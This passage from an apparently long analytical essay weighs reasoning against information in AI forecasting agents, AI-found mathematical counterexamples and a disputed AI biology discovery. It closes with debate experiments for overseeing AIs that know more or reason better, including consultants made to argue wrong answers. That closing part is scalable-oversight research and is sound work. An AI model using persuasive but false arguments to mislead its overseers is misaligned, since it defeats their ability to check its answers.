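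Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, found a much larger effect when they reduced the influence of memory on a model's answers. Their method uses a prompt designed to bring up what the model remembers about a share, then makes answers that depend on those memories less likely. For the most affected of five models, simulated returns fell by 67.1% on average in the years covered by its training data. In 2025, after the training data ended, the three larger models' returns hardly changed, which suggests that the method removed memory rather than skill. The test covered only five shares, all in very large companies, whose past prices are especially likely to appear in a model's training data.

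*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a way to measure how much a model has memorised. For Meta's Llama 3.3, whose training data end in December 2023, the measure is clearly positive for earlier years and drops to almost zero in 2024. Testing a model only on events after its training data end keeps memorisation from affecting the results, but popular models are so new that there is little later data to test them on. Training a model from scratch for each date avoids that limit but takes a lot of computing.

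## AI forecasters with and without web search

Live forecasting contests cover events that haven't happened yet, so a language model can't have memorized the outcomes. AI systems now do about as well in these contests as the best human forecasters.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that on 20 August a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part in any such competition.

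Comparing teams depends less on luck than reading a leaderboard, since someone always ranks first. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. A point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. They still do slightly better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot.

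The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard each side's questions were. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading systems are usually specialised systems from forecasting startups, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

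These standings show how accurate the AIs are, but not why. An agent that searches the web can read far more than a person in the same time, so its accuracy might come mainly from the evidence it finds.

### How a forecasting agent works

An AI forecasting agent is a language model inside a program that lets it look things up. The top system on ForecastBench comes from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves pages and drops those that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

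*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a different system, in which an agent has up to ten steps. At each step it can search, open a page, fetch a data series such as a share price, or submit its answer. It also updates a short record of its beliefs, which holds a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still to investigate.

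One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It went up to 65% after learning that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. After several more searches that turned up nothing useful, it found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, concluded that such sites take a year or more to update, and submitted 28%. The name did not appear in time. The agent's four other runs missed that the map images were fixed.

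Murphy runs the agent five times on each question and averages the forecasts as log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). For example, forecasts of 90% and 99% have log odds of 2.20 and 4.60, which average to 3.40, or a probability of 96.8%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 94.5%. A last step can rescale the log odds to correct over- or underconfidence, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

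Averaging five runs pools evidence as well as reducing noise, because each run reads different pages.

### The case that search is the bottleneck

FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* argues that search, not reasoning, limits how well agents forecast. The firm compared rerunning whole agents with rerunning only the last step, in which an agent turns its research into a probability. In three such comparisons, the last step accounted for 22% to 29% of the variance between runs, so the research accounted for the rest.

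This explains why two runs disagree, which is different from why they are wrong. If Y is the outcome and p̄ is the average forecast over many runs, the average score on a question is

E[(Y−p)²] = (Y−p̄)² + Var(p).

The 22% to 29% is a share of Var(p) alone, and a mistake that every run makes adds nothing to Var(p). Suppose all the runs misread a rule, as three of the four models did with the Panama Canal's cap on transits, and forecast between 48% and 52% for an event that doesn't happen. The variance is at most 0.0004, while the squared error is about 0.25. Even if search caused all of the variance, nearly all of the error would come from bad inference.

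The variance is also fairly small in practice. It was about 0.006 when Liptay and colleagues reran Opus on hard questions, compared with an average score of 0.131 on the full set.

FutureSearch also compared the facts that two agents cited on the same questions, using a language model as the judge. One agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus alone reported 23.7% of the decisive facts, those that nearly settle a question on their own, and GPT alone reported 7.5%. The comparison used just 32 questions, so the uncertainty ranges are wide (17.1% to 30.7% for Opus and 4.2% to 11.4% for GPT), but they don't overlap.

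The difference in what the agents reported is therefore probably real, but it may not reflect a difference in what they found, because the judge saw only their written explanations. If GPT read a decisive fact but left it out because it failed to see that it mattered, the fact would count as one that only Opus found, even though GPT's mistake was in inference. The comparison also can't include facts that both agents missed.

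In the most direct test, FutureSearch changed the evidence available to agents and measured the effect on their scores. It collected 52,000 findings from agents' explanations of 4,517 forecasts, typically facts such as the terms of a court order or the date of a board meeting. For each question, a program selected relevant findings dated before the cutoff, and an agent used them to revise its forecast. The Brier score improved by 0.0022 for the Opus agent and by 0.0166 for a GPT-5.6 agent.

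Pooling helps because some facts are hard to find. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a certain fact, it takes 14 runs to have a better than even chance that at least one finds it. The gain also grew with the size of the library. For the GPT agent, it rose from 0.0004 with the smallest version to 0.0019, 0.0098 and then 0.0166 with the largest.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 was missing useful facts, but weaker evidence of a general bottleneck, because Opus, the stronger agent, gained so little. The firm suggests that Opus had already found most of what mattered. If so, better search of the same kind would not help Opus much more, and its remaining errors come from poor inference or from events that nobody could have predicted with the evidence available. The library also reflects other agents' judgment, since it includes base rates they worked out and only the findings they thought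 worth recording.

FutureSearch adds that several leading models are similarly well calibrated when they get the same findings. But models with similar calibration can still differ in accuracy. In Liptay and colleagues' test with shared summaries, changing either the model or the prompt could move the score by 0.012, not much less than the 0.0166 that the GPT agent gained from 52,000 findings. FutureSearch sells forecasting agents that do this kind of research, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

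### Removing search, and removing the agent's notes

Murphy ran ablations on 400 resolved ForecastBench questions and concluded that the agent's record of beliefs matters almost as much as web search. Half of the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites and were about one-off events. The other half came from datasets and were about outcomes such as whether a share price would rise. On a scale derived from the Brier score, removing search lowered the agent's overall score by 4.6 points, and removing the record lowered it by 3.0.

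Those totals average two very different results. Converted back to Brier scores, they are as follows.

| Version of the agent | Market questions | Dataset questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.052 | 0.146 |
| Without web search | 0.098 | 0.151 |
| Without the record of beliefs | 0.065 | 0.175 |
| Without data tools | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| With a weaker model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.072 | 0.152 |

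Removing search nearly doubled the score on market questions, worsening it almost four times as much as removing the record did. On dataset questions, removing search made no statistically significant difference, but removing the record clearly worsened the score.

Dataset questions still need evidence. Without search, the agent could still download a share's price history, which was most of what it needed. On temperature questions, a fifth of the dataset half, the agent already had no search, because search results had distracted it from the statistics. Removing the data tools worsened its score from 0.146 to 0.168, which is a better measure of the value of evidence on dataset questions, although the agent could still look for the same figures on the web.

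The record may affect what the agent searches for as well as what it infers, because it lists what to find out next. Swapping in Gemini 3 Flash may likewise worsen both the search queries and the conclusions. To separate the effects of searching and inference, Murphy would have had to save the pages that the complete agent read and give them to the agent without the record.

For one-off events, search helped more than either the record of beliefs or the better model. Notes mattered almost as much as the web only on average across this benchmark's mix of questions, and search would have had a bigger lead if more of them had been market questions.

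### The same markets at five dates

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested how the value of search changes as an event approaches. They took 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet real money on events. Ten models forecast each market at five dates between its opening and its close, once with search and once without, for 15,000 forecasts in all. The models did not receive the market's price. The measure was

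skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

so 0 means the model did as well as the price and −1 means its score was twice as high.

Search improved every model's overall skill, by between 0.14 and 0.59. Averaged over the ten models, the gain was 0.06 just after a market opened, 0.20 a quarter of the way through, 0.23 at the halfway point, 0.34 at three quarters and 1.18 just before the close. Search should help more once there is more news to find, but the measure exaggerates the trend because it divides by the market's Brier score, which usually falls as the close approaches. The same improvement therefore looks bigger later on.

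With search, four of the ten models forecast more accurately than the market price just after the market opened. But traders get late news too, and just before the close all ten models had worse Brier scores than the market, by at least 70%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall skill with search, at −0.07. If we subtract the gain that each model got from search, Opus ranks fourth, at −0.59. It seems to have led because it was better at finding evidence, as in Liptay and colleagues' test of a later version.

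Search also reduced skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. By subject, it helped all ten models in macroeconomics and sports but hurt seven in politics and six in science and technology. The largest drop was GPT-5.2's in politics, from −0.005 without search to −0.484 with it. The model roughly matched the market using only memory and reasoning, but after searching, its Brier score was 48% higher than the market's.

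Unless this result is a fluke, reading the pages increased GPT-5.2's inference error by more than it lowered the floor. It could be a fluke, because each subject has only 30 markets and the five forecasts on each market tend to do well or badly together. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error.

Claude did best relative to the market when it made four to seven searches, and worse when it made 13 or more. It probably searched more on harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra searches made its forecasts worse.

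### How news can mislead a model

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) looks more closely at what goes wrong. It tested four models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Subject | Without news | With news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
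| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Over all six subjects, accuracy went from 64% to 62%, so the news did no good on balance. (The published Brier scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 has a score of 0.40 in geopolitics with 88% of its answers right, but a forecaster who is right that often can't score above 0.34 if the answers match the probabilities.)

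Some of the mistakes came from giving relevant news snippets too much weight. Without news, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June. With news, it read that the index was close to 6,000 and reaching record highs, and predicted that it would be. On another question, a model read headlines about a likely rise in tariffs on China and wrongly concluded that the rise would take effect by the deadline.

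A third mistake began with the search. The question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, but the search mostly returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model failed to notice the mix-up and answered as if the question were about the trucking show.

Each subject has only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy in that subject by four percentage points. The search was also crude, since its only query was the text of the question. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not get worse in any subject, and its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 66%. This suggests that better models are harder to mislead, though GPT-5.2's results in politics are a reason to doubt it.

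After its spring 2026 forecasting-bot tournament, Metaculus asked bot makers whether they had worked more on research or on reasoning, on a scale from 0 (research) to 4 (reasoning). Among 40 respondents, the answer had a correlation of −0.26 with the bot's score, so bots whose makers favoured research tended to score slightly higher. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and a sample this small is compatible with correlations from about −0.53 to +0.06. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots in this way, and none was significant after it corrected for the number of tests. Good bots are also overrepresented, because only prize winners had to answer the survey.

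### When a date filter lets in the future

Most of these tests are past-casting. Live web search is a serious problem for past-casting because search engines' date filters don't reliably keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions and retrieved about 100 pages for each from Google, with the filter set to exclude anything published after the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date. For 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

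Later information gets in by several routes:

- Editors update old pages. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Websites add links to new stories. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which was exactly what the question asked about.
- Dates can be wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
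- Silence can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which implied that there had been none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested the effect of such leaks by having GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 of the questions. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major later information. Google had returned a page that revealed the answer for every one of these questions, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set. An agent that opens ten pages rather than a hundred would also run into fewer leaks.

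In the same experiment, the model scored 0.244 without any pages, so an average of 73 clean pages per question barely improved its forecasts. Search that doesn't leak later information may still help. The clean set left out every page with any later information, and the most relevant pages are often the ones that editors keep up to date. GPT-OSS-120B is also not among the strongest models and may have struggled to pick out what mattered from so much text.

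A leaked page can reach the agent only when search is on, so leaks make search look more valuable relative to inference than it is. Lee and colleagues relied on date filters and reported no check for leaks. A filter that is wrong by a few days would distort the results most just before the close, when they found a large gain from search. However, the models were still far behind the market at that point, which would be very unlikely if they had often seen the answer.

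Murphy took more care to keep out later information, using a second model to screen every search result. An audit of 200 questions found that only 21 of the 1,375 results that got through (1.5%) were leaks, but if each concerned a different question, the leaks could have affected about a tenth of the questions. The screening also threw out 577 results that were clean according to the audit. Losing them makes search look less valuable than it is, which partly offsets the effect of the leaks.

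### Market prices as borrowed information

A market price reflects what traders know and what they have concluded from it, so a forecaster who sees the price benefits from both without doing the research or reasoning. In ForecastBench's main tournament, every entrant sees a price for each market question, recorded ten days before forecasts are due.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the 527 entrants that had enough resolved market questions. 442 scored reliably worse than the market price, and none scored reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to doing so. The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which included ten more days of news than the price entrants were shown, though Dominus describes the 442 as worse than that earlier price. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the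 273 entries still did no better than someone who had copied the earlier price.

ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So nearly all of these models' apparent skill came from the traders, and the models' own reasoning made the forecasts slightly worse.

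Murphy's tests show how the price overlaps with search. Converted to Brier scores, the results on market questions were:

| | Without the price | With the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| Complete agent, with search | 0.052 | 0.025 |

The market price improved the score of the model alone by 0.058 but the complete agent's score by only 0.027, presumably because the agent had already found some of what the traders knew. Averaging these two gains, as the Shapley value does, attributes 0.043 of the total gain of 0.079 to the price, a little more than half, and the rest to the agent's searching, tools and notes together.

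Repeating the price would have scored 0.034, which is better than the model alone but worse than the complete agent. Murphy reports that this agent was the only system tested that beat the price by a statistically significant margin. It did so on past questions, while the entrants that Dominus studied were forecasting live. Some of its lead may come from newer information, because an agent that searches up to the due date can read ten days of news that the price it was shown does not include. That part of the lead would not be evidence of better judgment than the traders'.

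A model's forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters will often agree. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, found that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. That is hard to explain without copying, but lower correlations are ambiguous. People use the price too, and one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. On market questions, the AI and the superforecasters therefore both started with the information in the price, and their similar performance mainly reflects how much each could add to it. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100.

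An agent can also find prices through ordinary search. Lee and colleagues withheld the Kalshi price, but search helped most in macroeconomics and sports, where economists' forecasts and bookmakers' odds are plentiful online. Search may therefore have given the models other people's conclusions as much as facts.

### Evidence from live tournaments

Metaculus's bot tournaments avoid leakage because the events haven't happened when the bots forecast them. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so copying those forecasts can't explain the narrow gap between the two teams, although a bot could still look up market prices elsewhere.

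*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which Metaculus entered dozens of simple bots with the same prompt. Eleven of them used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and their scores differed by no more than would be expected by chance. Among bots that all used the news service AskNews, the choice of model seemed to matter more. The best, on GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points per question against the other Metaculus bots, while one on DeepSeek V3.1 in twelfth place averaged 5.9, though their margins of error overlap. DeepSeek-R1 is also an old model, and a stronger one might benefit more from a better search service.

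None of these simple bots finished in the top ten of the full tournament. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research at once, including two news and search services and a tool that takes screenshots of the web pages that would settle the question, and it averaged several forecasts. Its success is consistent with the idea that thorough research improves forecasts, but it differed from the simple bots in its models and averaging as well as its research. Entering the same bot twice, once with its research cut back to a single news service, would show how much of its lead came from the extra evidence.

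## AI discoveries in mathematics and biology: how far reasoning goes without new data

Forecasters always need evidence about the world, so separating their reasoning from their research takes an experiment. Mathematics needs no observations, so anyone who settles an old conjecture does so mainly through better inference. AI settled several old conjectures in 2026.

### Two conjectures that AI disproved

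In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of 10,000 points, 100 by 100, there are 19,800 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart. If neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, there are 56,248, because points can also be one unit apart diagonally (three steps across and four up make a distance of five steps). With ever finer spacings, the number of partners per point (points one unit away) grows without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any ε above 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

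On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who called it the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

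The proof used known tools that apparently nobody had applied to this problem before. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says the model invented nothing fundamentally new. Litt's colleague Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI has an edge because it can try every known method and keep going longer when the work gets difficult.

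Even this advantage may come partly from having more information. A language model has read far more mathematics than any one person, and a theorem is evidence only for those who have read it. One could test how much this matters by giving mathematicians the theorems that the proof relies on and seeing whether they could finish it, although the list would be a big hint.

The second result is easier to examine. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby points never land in the same place, so the map can be undone locally. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone,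 so no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X in July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it using the company's model Fable 5. In Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), it is the map that sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

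(1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)

y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm in a moment. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone can check these values by hand. For the second point, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and all higher ones, but it remains open in two.

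### Hard to find and quick to check

Finding this map by trial and error would have been hopeless. Its polynomials have degree seven, so their derivatives have degree at most six, and the determinant, a sum of products of three derivatives, can have degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. Each of the map's three polynomials has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 numbers to adjust to satisfy those equations. (In his post, Terence Tao gives 1,299 equations, apparently an arithmetic slip, and compares them with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial, but the conclusion is the same.) Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

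Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which Tao sets out in fairly elementary terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them could have come from L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic and the map can't be undone. But if L and Q share no root, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so one can keep track of which root belongs to L and undo the map locally.

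But the conjecture requires ordinary three-dimensional space, and the space of such pairs is different. Tao shows that a polynomial change of variables can turn a well-chosen slice of it into ordinary space, though he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why this works. The difficulty lay mostly in thinking to look among products of polynomials, which would have made the search far smaller.

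Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle in less than a day. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement. The unit distance result took more work to check because it concerns infinitely many arrangements and mathematicians had to follow a proof.

The Jacobian result itself is more certain than the AI's share in it. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Fable with work leading to the map. This leaves unclear how much Alpöge steered the model. The success rate of such attempts is also hard to estimate, because people announce the conjectures an AI settles and rarely mention the ones it fails to settle.

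### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Mathematicians can verify a counterexample without knowing how an AI found it, but whether finding it counts as a feat of reasoning depends on the method. A discovery in biology has led to an argument about this.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that the company's AI had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From these they chose 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed them to 20, and wrote a report on each of the 20.

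One of the 20 was ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In laboratory tests, the repeats were copied into short RNA molecules during an infection, but nobody knows yet what the system does.

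Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team made the discovery first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects what he and Anthropic told The New York Times. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. They had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

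Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Recul reports that Mestre still called the result "essentially the same finding", but he did not allege deliberate copying and said he couldn't demonstrate any. By October he was emphasising an explanation he thought more plausible, that the search had relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

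Anthropic's technical report gives this some support. As Bot Mutiny notes, the report says that the search ran without human intervention, but that afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

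### What would settle the dispute

The discovery has at least three possible sources: the agents' reasoning and search, the Copenhagen team's private information, and hints from Anthropic's own scientists. More than one may have contributed.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak, because both teams were describing the same viruses. If agents with no private information would have reported this system half the time, the match would be at most twice as likely with a leak as without one, so it could at most double the odds that a leak occurred. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If he is right, the discovery was less new than Anthropic thought, but also easier to make without Mestre's files.

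Shared mistakes would be much better evidence of a leak than shared facts. If Claude's reports repeated an error from Mestre's drafts, or drew the boundary of the system in the same arbitrary place, coincidence would be hard to believe. It would also point strongly to a leak if Claude connected the nickname "jumbotrons" with these enzymes without looking anything up, and the team had never used the name publicly. Failing to make the connection would prove little, since a model can learn an idea without its label. Mestre's dated drafts could show that he was first, but not that anything reached Anthropic.

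Another test would be to repeat the search many times with a model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen team shared anything. If that model found ART about as often as the original one, the private information wasn't needed. A lower rate would be ambiguous, because an older model is probably also worse at biology. Publishing the prompt and the agents' full logs would show how much the scientists had steered the agents. A general request for unusual enzymes would support Anthropic's account, while a request for repeats beside reverse transcriptases in large phages would support Mestre's.

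Even by Anthropic's account, this discovery depended less on reasoning alone than the Jacobian counterexample did. One agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". They were apparently easy to notice once the agent was looking at that stretch of DNA, so much of the advantage came from examining so many stretches. Choosing 20 systems out of 3,500 did take judgment, but nobody can say how good that judgment was until biologists have studied the other 19 and a sample of the ones the agents rejected.

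Critics say spotting the pattern was the easy part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises a story in MIT Technology Review, cites a biologist's widely shared post arguing that the real discoveries come from working out what such a system does. Other scientists can easily confirm that the repeats exist by looking at the DNA, but they need experiments to learn what the repeats do.

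### Getting more from each experiment

Reasoning can reduce the number of those experiments needed, but it can't replace them. Suppose a program has stopped working because of one of 16 recent changes. Undoing the changes one at a time takes about eight tests on average. Undoing half of them at once, then half of whichever group contains the faulty change, and so on, takes four. The first one-at-a-time test yields only about a third of a bit of information, because undoing a single change nearly always leaves the program broken, while each halving test yields a full bit. No reasoning could get the average below four, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities.

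In real research, scientists seldom start with a complete list of possible causes, but a reasoner who thinks of the right one early can still skip many experiments.

The effect on the speed of research depends on how much of the time goes on experiments. If that share is s, and better choices halve the time spent on experiments while everything else stays the same, the work speeds up by a factor of

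1 / ((1−s) + s/2).

With s at one half, research goes 1.3 times as fast. With s at 0.9, it goes 1.8 times as fast.

### Can reasoning make up for missing data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people badly underestimate how much a strong reasoner could learn from a little data. In his story, a civilisation much cleverer than ours receives a slow message from another universe through changes in the brightness of stars, and uses it to work out the senders' physics. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

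Yudkowsky's argument doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because a few frames of video contain many bits and a physical theory can be written in relatively few. But most of those bits don't help to choose between theories. Near the Earth's surface, the effects that distinguish Einstein's gravity from Newton's are around one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying the reasoner would consider general relativity and perhaps still prefer Newton. His claim is about how quickly a reasoner can think of the right idea, not how quickly it can confirm it.

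In mathematics the two are nearly the same, which is why the Jacobian counterexample fits his view so well. Mathematicians had plenty of evidence, but the conjecture stood for 87 years until someone found a polynomial map that disproved it.

CRISPR's history offers partial support from biology. In 2005, Francisco Mojica suggested from sequence data alone that the system was a form of immunity, because some of the DNA between CRISPR repeats matched known viral sequences. Other researchers confirmed this experimentally two years later. A better reasoner might likewise guess what ART does from existing sequences, but biologists would still have to test the guess.

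In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he lists limits that more intelligence can't simply remove. One is the speed of the physical world, since cells and animals take time to grow. Another is a lack of data, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He thinks AI will gradually get around many of these limits, for example through better experiments.

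ART fits this quite well. The agents needed less than a day to find the pattern, and weeks after the announcement its function was still unknown. Even if thinking took no time, the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects would require experiments to take no more than a tenth of the time research as a whole takes today. Choosing better experiments and running more of them in parallel would help, but neither would shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

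Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI could not forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, who are already close to the irreducible error, the part that comes from chance in the events. This limit can't apply to mathematics, which has no irreducible error.

In forecasting, the near tie between professionals and the best bots in summer 2026 is what they would expect. But two groups can tie while both still have room to improve, and the bots had been far behind a year earlier. A better test is whether equally accurate forecasters agree. If two forecasters had the same evidence and had both reached the lowest error it allows, they would give the same probability on every question, so any disagreement means that at least one of them could still improve through better inference. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the remaining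 error is irreducible in their sense, because more evidence could reduce it.

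## Checking an AI that knows more or reasons better: the debate experiments

An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, can be at a disadvantage for two reasons. The AI may have an information edge because it has read something the overseer hasn't, such as a contract or an obscure web page. Showing the overseer the missing text may then be enough. Or the AI may have an inference edge, where both have read everything relevant but only the AI can work out what follows from it. The overseer then needs some reason beyond the text itself to believe the conclusion.

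Debate is one of the most studied ways of helping such an overseer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that the judge can recognise the right answer without being able to find it alone. Irving and his colleagues meant debate to train AIs, by rewarding whichever one the judge believes, but most experiments tell existing models to argue.

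Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Researchers normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

### Hiding the story from the judge

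In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave AI debaters information that the judges lacked. The debaters received science-fiction stories, typically about 5,000 words long, and questions with two possible answers. The judges saw the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so the judges could tell which quotations were genuine.

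| Help for the judge | AI judges | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between guessing and reading. Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by having them generate several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably prefer. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

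The judges seem to have benefited more from the quotations than from the arguments. In Khan and colleagues' results, quotations alone helped more than quotations and arguments together, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Khan and colleagues also warn that their findings apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

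### Letting the judge see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when the judge's weakness is reasoning. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, including mathematics, coding and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. The ninth task used images. In the main experiments, the debaters ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

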